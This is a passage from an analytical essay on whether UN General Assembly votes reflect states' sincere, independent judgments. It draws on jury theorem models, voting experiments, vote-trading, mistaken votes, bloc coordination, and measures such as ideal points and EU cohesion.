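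Curiously, honesty can return if the jurors don't know one another's leanings. Under majority rule, a juror who is readier to convict now takes a risk by lying. The lie may persuade two cautious colleagues to convict when the juror wants a conviction. But the colleagues may share the juror's own leanings, and then the lie may cause them to convict when all three signals point to innocence, which none of them would want. Let r be the probability that any given juror is cautious, and p the probability that a signal is correct. The juror who is readier to convict will be honest if

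((1 − r) / r)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

and the same condition with r and 1 − r exchanged keeps the cautious jurors honest. If signals are right 80 percent of the time, everyone is honest as long as r is between about 0.36 and 0.64.

Under unanimity, uncertainty about what other members want doesn't encourage honesty. A juror who has exaggerated the case for conviction can still block it alone, so the lie carries no risk. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that full honesty under unanimity essentially requires everyone to know that all the members always want the same thing. They also conclude that making speakers declare their interests before a public debate may lead them to share less of what they know. But their argument is about claims that nobody can check, and someone who can produce a document has less room to lie.

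*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) allows voters any form of conversation before they vote, public or private, over any number of rounds. It finds that all voting rules short of unanimity then make the same outcomes possible in equilibrium. The voters can agree on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Since no single vote can then change the result, even a member who preferred the other option has no reason to defect. The vote might be unanimous and correct, but an observer would still need to have heard the discussion to know what each member thought.

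### Laboratory juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested several of these predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of subjects voted on which of two jars the experimenters had picked, with one jar standing for guilt and the other for innocence. One held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held the reverse. Before the vote, each subject privately drew one ball from the picked jar, and its color indicated the correct jar 70 percent of the time.

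For these signals, the unanimity model predicts that subjects with an innocent signal will vote to convict 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent of the time in groups of six. The actual rates were 36 and 48 percent, so subjects voted to convict more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted. Contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) describes the subjects' behaviour as sensible play with random errors, which would explain the difference, because a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction under unanimity.

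Some groups held a straw poll before voting. Gerardi and Yariv note that these subjects tended to reveal their signals, though not as fully as Coughlan's theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Goeree and Yariv compared voting with and without free discussion, and varied the voting rule and how far the subjects' interests conflicted. Without discussion, simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity produced clearly different results, much as theory predicts. With discussion, subjects mostly shared their signals openly, the differences between rules shrank, and decisions improved under every rule.

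Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory of abstention in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009). They varied electorate size, the number of partisans and the subjects' prior beliefs. Uninformed subjects behaved as if they understood the swing voter's curse, and they adjusted their votes to offset partisans, although not completely. Turnout, margins of victory and decision quality were all close to the theory's predictions.

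Not every experiment has supported the theory. McMurray cites work by Esponda and Vespa in which subjects failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. Still, the laboratory evidence suggests that groups decide fairly well, particularly when they can talk. It gives less reason to expect the same of governments, because in the common-interest experiments the experimenters created the shared aim by paying everyone for the right answer, and nobody outside the group offered them money to vote the other way.

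### Where the argument breaks down

The results change sharply when voters want opposite things. Suppose a town is voting on a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. Both groups want to know the facts, but neither wants the other to act on them. Kim and Fey (2005) showed that majority voting in such conflicts has equilibria in which the minority almost surely gets its way in one of the two cases, which can leave as many as two thirds of the voters unhappy with the result.

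The housing example comes from *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, in which Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) worked out how large the majority has to be when each side can coordinate its votes. Suppose that 70 percent of voters are landlords, and that a voter sees evidence of rising rents with probability 0.9 if the tax would raise them and 0.4 if it would lower them. The landlords' safest plan is for each landlord to vote no after seeing evidence of falling rents, and to vote yes about 77 percent of the time after seeing evidence of rising rents. About 69 percent of landlords then vote for their real interest, whether the tax would raise rents or lower them.

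This is not enough. If all the tenants vote yes and the tax would in fact lower rents, they are joined by the 31 percent of landlords who vote yes by mistake, and the tax passes with about 51.5 percent. The landlords can respond by voting no more often, but then the tenants do better by switching to no, and the two sides never settle. With these signals, a stable outcome exists only if the landlords make up more than

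(0.9 + 0.4) / (2 × 0.9) ≈ 72 percent

of the voters. If the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, so that the evidence is weaker, the figure rises to 83 percent. A cleverer procedure can sometimes lower the threshold, but Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, there is a point below which no procedure works.

Their model lets the whole minority act as one, which may be too pessimistic. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of coalitions. With the 0.9 and 0.4 signals, a majority of between 56 and 72 percent can still get its way in a stable outcome if no coalition includes more than about 28 percent of all voters. As the majority shrinks towards one half, the limit falls to about an eighth of voters. The theorem is about very large electorates, but an eighth of the UN's 193 members is about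 24, fewer than the European Union's 27.

Uncertainty about what others want can make jurors more honest in discussion, but it can also lead a well-meaning group to the wrong decision if it votes without discussion. According to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, large electorates generally stop choosing as if fully informed once voters are unsure of the overall distribution of preferences. In the 1,000-member example, the 80 uninformed voters cancelled out the partisans because they knew which side had more partisans, and by how many. Suppose instead that either side is equally likely to be ahead by 80, and that each option is equally likely to be the better one. The uninformed voters can then offset one of these imbalances only by making the other worse. The best they can do is to be right every time in one case and half the time in the other, or 75 percent overall.

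In *Condorcet Meets Ellsberg* (2016), Andrew Ellis found a different weak point. He kept the common interest but assumed that voters are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike acting on probabilities they don't know. They consider a range of probabilities and judge each choice by the worst of them. Such a voter may prefer hedging, for instance by tossing a coin, to relying on evidence of uncertain quality. Ellis gave conditions under which the correct option wins no more than half the time in at least one state of the world, however large the electorate. This seems a realistic worry for questions about a new technology, where nobody can say how reliable the available evidence is.

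McMurray's results hold despite some disagreement among voters, but only if they have enough in common to value one another's expertise. He thinks they usually do, because nearly everyone wants peace, economic stability and less crime, and he suggests that much political argument is about how to achieve these goals. The same may be true of governments that disagree about how an AI system should behave. But McLennan's argument requires voters to share an idea of a good outcome and care about nothing else, because his proof depends on a voter being able to gain only by making the group more likely to be right. If a government also gains or loses by how it votes, it may do better by departing from the strategies that are best for the group, so those strategies may no longer be an equilibrium.

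## Why states face different incentives from jurors

Governments at the United Nations have reasons to care about how they vote as well as about the decision, because other governments and their own citizens can see their votes and react to them.

### The value of a single vote

Suppose a government is choosing between yes and no. It does better by voting yes if

πV + E + S > 0

Here π is the probability that the government's vote is pivotal, and V is how much more the government values the text being adopted than defeated. E is how much more it values being on record in favour than against. S is what allies, patrons and home audiences would give it for a yes, minus what they would give for a no. V, E and S can each be negative.

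The jurors in the earlier models have only the first term. To account for the pivotal argument, V has to be the value the government would put on adoption if it knew the others had tied. That value can be negative even when the government's own evidence favours the text. But V is multiplied by π, so the argument hardly matters when π is tiny.

V is often small at the UN as well, because nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. The value to a government of adopting a text therefore depends entirely on what other governments then choose to do about it. Maggi and Morelli, in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, use this lack of enforcement to explain why so many organisations require unanimity.

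If each of the other 192 members votes yes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that they split 96 to 96 is

π = C(192, 96) · p^96 · (1 − p)^96

The table shows how fast this falls as opinion becomes more one-sided, and how much weight it leaves to an outcome worth $50 million to the government.

| Chance that each other state votes yes | Chance of being pivotal | Weight of a $50 million outcome |
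|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8% | $2.9 million |
| 0.55 | 2.2% | $1.1 million |
| 0.6 | 0.11% | $57,000 |
| 0.7 | 3 in a billion | 15 cents |
| 0.8 | about 10^−20 | less than a trillionth of a dollar |

Suppose a patron offers $1 million for the opposite vote. A government that places no value on stating its view would refuse the offer in the first two rows and accept it in the other three.

The last row is unrealistic because governments never know p exactly. If there is one chance in a thousand that an apparently lopsided vote is really balanced, the probability of being pivotal is about one in 17,000, and the expected value of deciding the $50 million outcome is about $2,900. That is vastly more than the figure in the table but still too little to outweigh a serious quarrel with an ally.

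Most recorded votes in the General Assembly are lopsided. Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, examined 994 contested votes from 1999 to 2010. On average, 71 percent of members voted yes and 6 percent voted no, while the rest abstained or were absent. The result may not be close even when large groups openly disagree. In November 2025, the European Union tried to amend a trade text from the Group of 77, but the Second Committee rejected the amendment by 103 votes to 54, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Twenty-five states would have had to change sides to reverse the result.

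In votes like these, the first term is close to zero, so states have little of the incentive that can lead jurors to vote against their own evidence. A foreign ministry does not need to work out what a 96–96 tie would reveal. E and S keep their full value because the government receives both whatever the result.

Governments often care about the size of a majority, not only whether there is one. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) tracks the number of states voting for pro-Ukrainian resolutions, which fell from 141 just after the Russian invasion of 2022 to 79 in December 2025. A government that wants to show support for Ukraine adds one to that number whether or not its vote is pivotal. It may even vote for a text it thinks is badly drafted to avoid lowering the total. That vote would be strategic, but it would not depend on inferring anything from a tie.

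### Do non-binding votes make states more honest?

If a vote binds nobody and can't change the result, a government may as well say what it thinks. Some governments seem to do this. In November 2025 the UN's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a text on consumer product safety by 171 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. It adopted another, on information technology for development, by 174 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against. The American delegation can't have expected to defeat either text and was voting expressively, to put a position on record.

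But the position may not be an answer to the question being voted on. Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025) reproduces the American explanations for another committee's texts that session. In them, the United States said it wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security and move away from "bloated, ideological multilateralism". If the same attitude lay behind its vote on consumer safety, that vote was probably sincere, but it is better evidence of what Washington thinks of the UN than of what it thinks about consumer safety.

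The low stakes also reduce what a government loses by voting insincerely. With πV close to zero, a government that sells its vote gives up only E, which may be small too. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, points out that equal voting gives small countries a great deal of power over matters they care little about, and so a strong incentive to sell their votes. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, note that countries on average side with the United States more often on votes that the State Department has marked as important than on others. This is consistent with the idea that pressure works, although the department chooses which votes to mark and may favour those where it expects other countries to side with it.

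Assembly votes can be worth buying even though they lack legal force. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says Assembly resolutions have "political and moral clout" because every state belongs to the Assembly. A patron who wants that clout has to collect votes, including many that won't decide anything.

So both conclusions are right, but for different states. The United States has strong views on many texts, and few governments can reward or punish it for a vote. A small state with no satellites may care little how it votes on an arms race in outer space, but a great deal about its relations with a large neighbour. This suggests that a no in a vote of 174 to 2 is usually better evidence of a government's attitude than any one of the 174 yeses, since the dissenter gave up the safety of voting with the majority.

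Even a purely expressive vote may tell others little about the evidence. *Mixed Motives and the Optimal Size of Voting Bodies* (Morgan and Vardy 2012) adds expressive motives to the jury model and shows that even arbitrarily small ones can change how people vote, because the chance of being pivotal shrinks as the group grows while the pleasure of taking a stand does not. Unless the wish to take a stand rarely conflicts with the wish to decide correctly, a large group does no better than a coin toss, and adding informed voters can make it less accurate. The Stanford entry's reassurance that a mild wish to express oneself can outweigh strategic calculation is therefore limited, because voters who wish to express an old loyalty will follow that loyalty and not the facts.

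Making voters care about being right does not always solve this problem. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2021), in *When voters like to be right*, studied committees whose members are rewarded both for a correct decision and for having voted correctly themselves, and found that the second reward can stop the committee from pooling its information. In the pandemic example, members who began by putting the chance of high risk at 30 percent would still think the risk probably low after a "high" signal, so a member who wants to have voted for the right option will vote against the restrictive policy whatever the signal. If everyone does this, the community is right 70 percent of the time, although it could be right more than 99 percent of the time. Each member votes for what they sincerely conclude, but an outsider can't tell from the votes whether most members saw "high" or "low" signals.

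### Trading votes across issues

A government can also obtain another government's vote by offering its own vote on something else, which political scientists call logrolling. The two votes may take place in the same institution or in different ones. Eldar distinguishes logrolling from vote-buying, in which a government gives money, a loan or the continuation of some benefit in exchange for a vote.

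Logrolling can leave everyone better off or worse off. Suppose three states vote by majority on two texts, with these gains and losses:

| | Text A | Text B | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| State 2 | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| State 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +3 | +3 | +6 |

If each state votes for its own interest, both texts fail by two votes to one, although each would do more good than harm. If States 1 and 2 agree to support each other's text, both pass and the group gains 6. If State 3 stood to lose 6 from each text instead of 1, States 1 and 2 would make the same bargain and the votes would be the same, but the group would lose 4.

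According to Eldar, whether such bargains are objectionable depends on the kind of decision. In a preference-decision, each state is supposed to pursue its own interest. Eldar's example is trade rules at the World Trade Organization, where he thinks negotiations could hardly work without such bargains. In a judgment-decision, states are supposed to choose what is best for the international community. His examples include Security Council resolutions and the election of judges to the International Court of Justice. A vote on what values AI systems should have would presumably be a judgment-decision too.

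Eldar defends some trades even in judgment-decisions. In 1994 the United States wanted the Security Council to authorise an intervention in Haiti, which Russia opposed, and Russia wanted recognition for its peacekeepers in Georgia. Eldar sees very strong indications that the United States promised to support the Georgia resolution and that Russia dropped its opposition on Haiti in return. He argues that both powers would probably have acted anyway, and that the bargain at least brought UN observers to both places. In effect, the trade gave states that would otherwise have voted selfishly a reason to vote for the common good.

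He admits that this depends on guesses about what would have happened without the deal. Even if the guesses are correct, the trade improved the decision without making the votes a better record of states' judgments. Russia's change of position doesn't show that it had come to view intervention in Haiti more favorably.

A vote seems to trade for more when it is more likely to decide the outcome. A few votes can decide an election to the Security Council, and Eldar reports that a vote for a Council candidate is usually exchanged for several votes in elections to other bodies. Such trading is normal even though the ballots are secret. Eldar suggests that secrecy may even help, since governments cannot be shamed for bargains that nobody can see. He also finds statistical evidence of vote-buying on non-binding resolutions, but doubts that it does much harm because the resolutions have little effect.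 That view is reasonable if the concern is what the Assembly accomplishes, but bought votes are still weaker evidence of states' judgments.

States trade votes partly because a single equal vote can't show how much they care about an issue. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the main alternatives and found all of them unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to the great powers than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests. Posner's summary, *Voting rules in international organizations*, lists supermajorities, weighted votes and vetoes at the World Bank, the Security Council and elsewhere.

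These rules give states very different chances of being pivotal. If every member has a veto, one state's choice is decisive whenever all the others agree. If each of 192 others is 99 percent likely to agree, this happens about 15 percent of the time, whereas under majority rule the same state would have practically no chance of affecting the result. A veto therefore again gives a state reason to base its vote on how much it values the outcome. It also gives other states a reason to press the holder, and Eldar notes that small countries at the World Trade Organization often can't bear the consequences of using the veto they formally have.

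Posner and Sykes suggest that quadratic voting could in theory do better. Voters buy votes on an issue at a cost equal to the square of the number bought, so 1 vote costs 1 unit, 2 cost 4 and 3 cost 9. Each further vote costs more than the last, so a voter who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. The result reflects how strongly states want each outcome, which is useful in a preference-decision, but a state may want an outcome badly without believing that it is right.

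### Who decides how a state votes

Although the discussion so far treats the state as a single decision-maker, officials in the capital usually settle a position and send instructions to the country's mission in New York, and a diplomat there casts the vote. A ministry with few staff may send instructions late, or only for the handful of texts it cares about.

Brazys and Panke looked for the effects of this in texts that come back year after year. They found 154 by matching titles, and counted every time a state's position differed from its previous one. Positions changed on roughly 10 percent of votes. The United States changed position about five times in a typical annual session, and India and China three times each. The Republic of the Congo averaged almost 25 changes, and Vanuatu, Tuvalu and several other small island states more than 30. In the poorest countries, with incomes of about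 $150 a person, the chance of a change on any given vote was 18.5 percent, nearly seven times the chance in the richest.

Some of these changes may not be changes of mind. Brazys and Panke count absence as a position, so a state that missed a vote one year and attended the next is recorded as having changed. They also match texts by title, so the wording may have changed between votes. They try to allow for this by separating a state's first change on a text from later ones. A single change often follows new wording, as when the EU's members all switched to abstaining on an anti-racism text in 2011 after negotiating softer language. Repeated switching is harder to explain this way. Of the 53 changes by the United States, 36 were first changes, compared with 125 of the 361 by the Gambia. States that depended heavily on aid were especially prone to repeated switching, which Brazys and Panke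 think may reflect competing offers from donors.

Their interviews with more than 60 diplomats point to another explanation. One said that in small missions "sometimes delegates here write their own instructions", so a friendly word in New York could achieve more than a formal approach to the capital. An American diplomatic cable from 2007 recommended spending time with the small island delegations and giving them written talking points to pass on to their governments. When a delegate decides alone, the vote may be sincere and well informed, but it is one diplomat's judgment rather than a government's. If another delegation supplied the talking points, the vote may not even reflect the diplomat's own judgment.

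A state's position can change with its government. In February 2025 the United States voted against a Ukrainian resolution condemning the Russian invasion, as The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025) reports. Under the previous president, Joe Biden, it had led the effort to win votes for Ukraine. Each position may have reported what the administration of the day believed, so any claim about what "the United States" thinks of the invasion needs a date.

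The general effect of a change of leader is less clear. Heraty and Kilby summarise work by Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, who found that countries often move towards the United States after a change of leader, mainly on votes that Washington has marked as important. That looks more like an effort to repair relations than a change of opinion. But Brazys and Panke cite another study with the opposite result, and they found little sign in their own data that a change of regime makes a state more likely to shift. Other research that Heraty and Kilby discuss finds that democracies are usually steadier than autocracies because more people have to agree before a policy changes, though the American reversal on Ukraine is a large exception.

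### Votes cast by mistake

Some votes don't report anyone's judgment, because the delegate pressed the wrong button or was out of the room. Since the 1950s the UN has let delegations say afterwards how they "had intended" to vote. The meeting record includes a note of the correction, but the official result stays the same.

In a draft paper, Heraty and Kilby collected these corrections to the voting record for 1960 to 2024. They found about 5,900 among more than a million individual votes, or roughly one in 200. Three quarters came from delegations that had missed the vote, and 90 percent of those said they would have voted in favour. Among uncorrected votes, excluding absences, about 79 percent were in favour. So the corrections are not a random sample of mistakes, and states may be more willing to correct the record when doing so puts them with the majority.

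Well-staffed delegations make mistakes too. On Christmas Eve 2024, the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by recorded vote. The United States voted for two paragraphs of a text on the effects of nuclear war, and later reported that it had meant to vote against both. In 1980 it announced that it had voted in error for a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements. At the other end of the scale, a former American delegate told Heraty and Kilby about a Pacific island country whose representative in the 1980s was a dentist living near New York, who came to vote when his appointments allowed. (They could not identify him.)

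Separate votes on single paragraphs give delegates more chances to make mistakes. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows 19 votes on one Japanese text about nuclear disarmament. Separate votes also reveal differences in support that a single vote would hide. In this case, 94 states voted for one paragraph and 145 for the whole text, so at least 51 states voted for the text without having voted for that paragraph. Haste is probably not the main cause of errors. Heraty and Kilby found fewer missed votes and fewer corrections on days with many votes, perhaps because more delegations make sure to attend.

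A dissenting vote is good evidence of what a government thinks only if the government meant to cast it, and a mistake can look like a considered position. In November 2025 the Second Committee adopted a text on developing countries' debt by 126 votes to 3, with 49 abstentions. The United States, Argentina and Grenada voted against. Grenada had also voted for a failed European amendment to the same text, so its vote against the text looked deliberate. According to the United Nations record, Grenada later said that it had intended to vote in favour.

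Amended votes also need careful interpretation. Heraty and Kilby found that a state is more likely to amend its vote if it first departed from its usual voting bloc. The state may be reassuring the bloc of its loyalty, or an unusual vote may be more likely to be an error, and they acknowledge that these explanations are hard to tell apart. Older datasets also mixed original and amended votes.

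## Bloc voting and the number of independent judgments

When all 27 members of the European Union vote the same way, each government may have studied the question and come to the same answer, or 27 delegates may have carried out one decision. The record shows 27 votes in either case, but under the jury theorem the majority's reliability depends on the number of independent judgments.

### How a bloc arrives at a common vote

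The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, but it coordinates its members' voting in all six Main Committees, according to its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). *Post-Brexit diplomacy* (2017), an article from the London School of Economics, calls the EU the best-organised and best-resourced group at the UN. Its members try to agree on joint statements, which resolutions to sponsor and how to vote.

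Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, interviewed twelve EU and national diplomats about how EU members coordinate their votes in the Assembly. The members meet every morning while the Assembly is in session. When a draft resolution arrives, they debate it, report to their capitals, and meet again to settle a position. The EU can do little to punish a government that departs from the common position on foreign policy, so it relies on persuasion and nagging. A Finnish official said the peer pressure was "very real". A German official recalled that when Cyprus wanted to abstain on a 2013 resolution about Georgia, the others told it that it was blocking consensus. That objection may have given Cyprus a good reason to change its vote without giving it a reason to change its judgment about Georgia.

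Blavoukos and Galariotis (2026) explain in *Drivers of differentiation between EU Member-states in the UN General Assembly* that group speakers customarily take the floor before individual states, which lets them set the tone of a debate. Even when EU members have a common position, they still make their own statements and occasionally vote out of line with it. The absence of a group statement doesn't necessarily mean that the members disagree. According to Wikipedia's *European Union and the United Nations*, the United Kingdom, then a member, blocked more than 70 EU statements in 2011 because they were worded as coming from "the EU" rather than "the EU and its member states".

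Other blocs are larger and looser. The African Group has 54 members. The Group of 77, which negotiates mainly on economic questions, now has 134. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961 by states outside the American and Soviet alliances, has about 120 and is most active on disarmament. Their memberships overlap heavily, and most African states belong to all three. A small African mission may therefore receive a ready-made position on nearly everything that comes to a vote.

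According to another article from LSE, members of a group avoid isolation, but they have to compromise, often end up with rigid positions, and have little time left after coordinating to talk to states outside the group. Rigid positions make debate less likely to improve a decision, because a delegate who hears a good argument on the floor can't easily act on it once the group has settled its position.

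### The tax vote of 2023

In November 2023 the Second Committee voted on whether the UN should work towards a binding tax convention. Rich countries had long set most international tax rules through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Nigeria introduced the draft resolution for the African Group. The United Kingdom proposed replacing "framework convention" with the vaguer "framework", and Nigeria urged every delegation to vote against the change. The amendment failed by 55 votes to 107, with 16 abstentions, and the committee then approved the resolution by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*.

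Later that morning the committee divided in almost the same proportions on a quite different question, whether to keep a paragraph in a climate resolution. The paragraph called for sustainable development in an "innovative, coordinated, environmentally sound, open and shared manner". China asked delegations to support the Group of 77's position, and they kept the paragraph by 121 votes to 51, with 4 abstentions. It is hard to believe that 51 governments oppose development of that kind. The wording closely follows a Chinese government slogan, so many delegations were probably voting on whose language the UN should use.

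Governments had their own reasons for their positions in the tax vote, even though it looks like a contest between blocs. African governments wanted more of the tax revenue and a say in the rules, and OECD members were defending a system they had built. The result might have been similar even if the blocs had held no meetings.

The explanations of vote reveal more than the totals. Türkiye thought that the OECD's framework should remain the main one and regretted that the British amendment had failed. It seems to have opposed the text on the merits, but it abstained "as a close partner of Africa". Singapore voted for both the amendment and the final text, stressed its commitment to working with the African Group, and recorded its concerns about the convention. Norway abstained on both because it wanted broader agreement across regions. Mexico also abstained on the text. LSE had listed Mexico,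 Norway, Türkiye and Switzerland as states that are "in between" the major groups and find it hard to operate when group politics are strong. Abstaining lets such a state avoid offending either side, and observers can learn very little from it.

### Finding blocs in the voting record

The simplest way to measure a bloc is to count how often its members vote alike, but Lijphart (1963) showed in *The Analysis of Bloc Voting in the General Assembly* that small groups can look united by chance. If states chose at random between yes, no and abstaining, a group of three would not split between yes and no on a text 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for a group of ten.

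Lijphart compared states in pairs instead, so he didn't have to decide beforehand which states belonged together. He gave each pair one point for the same vote, half a point if only one of them abstained, and nothing if one voted yes and the other no. His index of agreement is the total divided by the number of votes. He tried it on 44 votes about colonial questions from 1956 to 1958. He warned that identical votes need not mean agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union often voted against the same proposal for entirely different reasons.

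Two states can also agree by chance, especially in an Assembly where most votes are yes. If each independently votes yes 80 percent of the time, both will vote yes on 64 percent of texts. According to Häge and Hug's *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, most measures of similarity ignore chance agreement.

Other researchers looked for the disputes behind the votes. Hayward Alker and Bruce Russett (1965) used factor analysis, which searches for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why certain votes go together. The conflicts between East and West and between North and South stood out. Soo Yeon Kim and Russett (1996) found that the North–South division had become the main one after the Cold War. Erik Voeten (2000) found instead that one dimension, from the United States and its allies to their critics, explained most voting both before and after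 1990, although Eastern Europe had changed sides.

Macon, Mucha and Porter (2010), in *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly*, treated states as a network, in which the link between two states is the number of times they voted alike. Their method divides the network into groups so as to maximise a quantity called modularity:

Q = (1 / 2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m), summed over all pairs i and j in the same group

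Here A_ij is the number of agreements between states i and j, k_i is state i's total agreements with all other states, and 2m is the sum of the k's for all states. The subtracted term is the agreement expected between two states based only on how much each agrees with everyone. A group therefore scores well only if its members agree with one another more than that, which deals with part of the problem of chance.

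For most of the Cold War, this method split the Assembly into East and West. From 1991 to 2008 it split it into North and South, with 39 states always in the northern group and 84 always in the southern one. The southern group matched the Group of 77 almost exactly. But states that vote alike do not necessarily coordinate as a bloc. In the session that began in 1956, the "East" contained some states that voted no on 43 percent of resolutions and others that mostly abstained when they didn't vote yes. They were probably close Soviet allies and neutral states, which the method grouped together because both differed from the West.

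The results also depend on what counts as a link. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* (2026) groups states and resolutions together and adds data about the countries. It links a state to a resolution only if the state voted yes, so it treats a no vote the same as an absence.

### Ideal points

The most widely used measure today is the ideal point, a statistical estimate of a state's position on a policy scale. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated one for each state in each year from 1946 to 2012. Their scale measures how close a state is to what they call the US-led liberal order.

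In outline, the model gives the probability that a state with ideal point θ votes yes, or at least doesn't vote no:

P(yes) = Φ(a − βθ)

P(yes or abstain) = Φ(b − βθ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The thresholds a and b, with a below b, describe how easy the text is to support, and β describes how sharply the text divides states along the scale. For a text critical of the United States with a = 0.5, b = 1 and β = 1, a state at −1 votes yes with probability 0.93. A state at +2 votes yes with probability 0.07, abstains with probability 0.09 and votes no with probability 0.84. The values of θ, a, b and β are unknown, so researchers estimate them by finding those that best fit all the votes together.

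A state's voting can seem to change when only the agenda has changed. If the Assembly votes on the Middle East more often than usual one year, the United States will seem to drift away from most other countries even if no country has changed its policy. Bailey and colleagues dealt with this by using texts that return year after year and keeping the model's thresholds for them fixed. The model then treats a change in how a state votes on these texts as movement by the state. Its estimates therefore separate real shifts in policy from noise better than pairwise measures do.

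Ideal points still only summarize votes, so a government that votes with its bloc out of loyalty gets the same ideal point as one that votes the same way out of conviction. A single scale also can't easily represent a government that is close to Washington on security but not on tax. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, add that such models discount more complicated patterns of dependence. These might arise, for example, if two states voted alike because both were following a third.

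### How united the European Union is

EU cohesion rose from 86 percent in the 1991–92 session to 97 percent in 2002–03, while cohesion across the whole UN rose from 70 to 78 percent, according to figures reproduced by Wikipedia. EU members are unanimous on only about four fifths of votes, according to the same article. This is compatible with high cohesion, since a single dissenter prevents unanimity but barely lowers the average.

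Hosli and Kantorowicz (2022), in *The European Union in the United Nations*, provide a more recent series based on ideal points. The standard deviation of EU members' ideal points fell to about 0.2 just before 2000 and stayed near that level until 2019, apart from a rise around 2010. Members are much less united in sponsoring resolutions. Since the late 2000s, only about half of them, on average, have sponsored the same resolutions, down from a peak of 64 percent.

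The EU is least united on nuclear weapons. Some members rely on NATO's nuclear deterrent, while others, such as Austria and Ireland, are among the strongest supporters of a ban. Ragger (2021), in a master's thesis covering 2004 to 2020, found that cohesion on disarmament had been falling for six years because members outside NATO were leaving the EU majority. Portela, Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Does CFSP co-ordination foster convergence?*, studied nuclear votes from 1979 to 2022 and found that three decades of formal coordination had hardly brought members closer together, though they hadn't moved further apart.

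All of these figures leave out the texts on which nobody asked for a vote. In 2024, only 95 of the Assembly's 342 draft resolutions went to a vote, according to a US State Department report cited by the Jewish Virtual Library. A bloc's cohesion on the other 247 is unknown.

### Discipline or shared views

Members of a bloc may vote together because they agree or because they feel they have to, and a cohesion figure doesn't distinguish between the two. States that join or leave a bloc offer a partial test. If members vote together because of bloc discipline, a state that leaves should start to vote differently.

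Mexico left the Group of 77 in 1994, but Macon and colleagues' method placed it in the southern group every year from 1991 to 2008. The Marshall Islands belongs to the Group of 77 but was always in the northern group. Neither case fits the idea that membership determines the vote, but they are only two cases, and the categories are broad enough to hide a moderate change in voting. The United States has never belonged to a group nearly as disciplined as the EU. Its reversal on Ukraine split it from its European allies, as Euronews (2025) reported, so their earlier agreement had evidently depended on what the US government wanted.

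For the EU, the best evidence comes from comparing members' votes in the UN General Assembly with the speeches their leaders give each September in the General Debate. Diplomats told Chelotti and colleagues that members coordinate their votes intensively but write these speeches alone. A German official called the speeches "the most sovereign thing" a country does at the UN. The speeches are therefore a rough guide to what governments think before anyone has pressured them.

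Chelotti and colleagues measured the speeches with a method called Wordscores, which scores each country's speech by how often it uses words that are more common in the EU's own speech than in, say, Russia's. New members' speeches moved closer to the EU's position when they joined and stayed there. If they had only been trying to please the EU as candidates, their speeches should have moved closer before they joined and drifted back afterwards. The countries that joined in 2004 also came to talk more about themes associated with the EU's foreign policy values. This suggests that some of the convergence is sincere.

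Hosli and Kantorowicz, however, found in the same kind of data that the members' speeches grew further apart for several years after 2011, while the spread of their ideal points did not similarly change. Part of the explanation may be that the members' speeches were measured against the EU's speech, which a different official began giving that year. But the members also spread out on a scale from the United States to Russia, which doesn't use the EU's speech. Hosli and Kantorowicz suggest that governments may have used their speeches to express national views because they had less freedom in their votes. By 2018 the speeches had become more alike again.

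These findings can both be true, since new members can move towards the EU's position while the membership as a whole becomes more varied. Together they suggest that EU votes reflect a good deal of real agreement, but overstate it. The nuclear votes support this reading, because they show that members do vote differently from the rest when they care enough. A united vote on such a subject would therefore be better evidence of agreement than a united vote on a text that most of the 27 governments barely noticed. There is no comparable evidence here for the African Group or the Non-Aligned Movement, so it would be unwise to assume that they work like the EU.

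Comparing each government's vote with how it had planned to vote before the morning meeting would be better still. Little is public about those plans apart from anecdotes such as the one about Cyprus.

### What blocs do to the jury theorem

Bloc discipline makes votes insincere and shared views do not, but both can make votes less independent. Even governments that vote sincerely may all have relied on the same report from Brussels.

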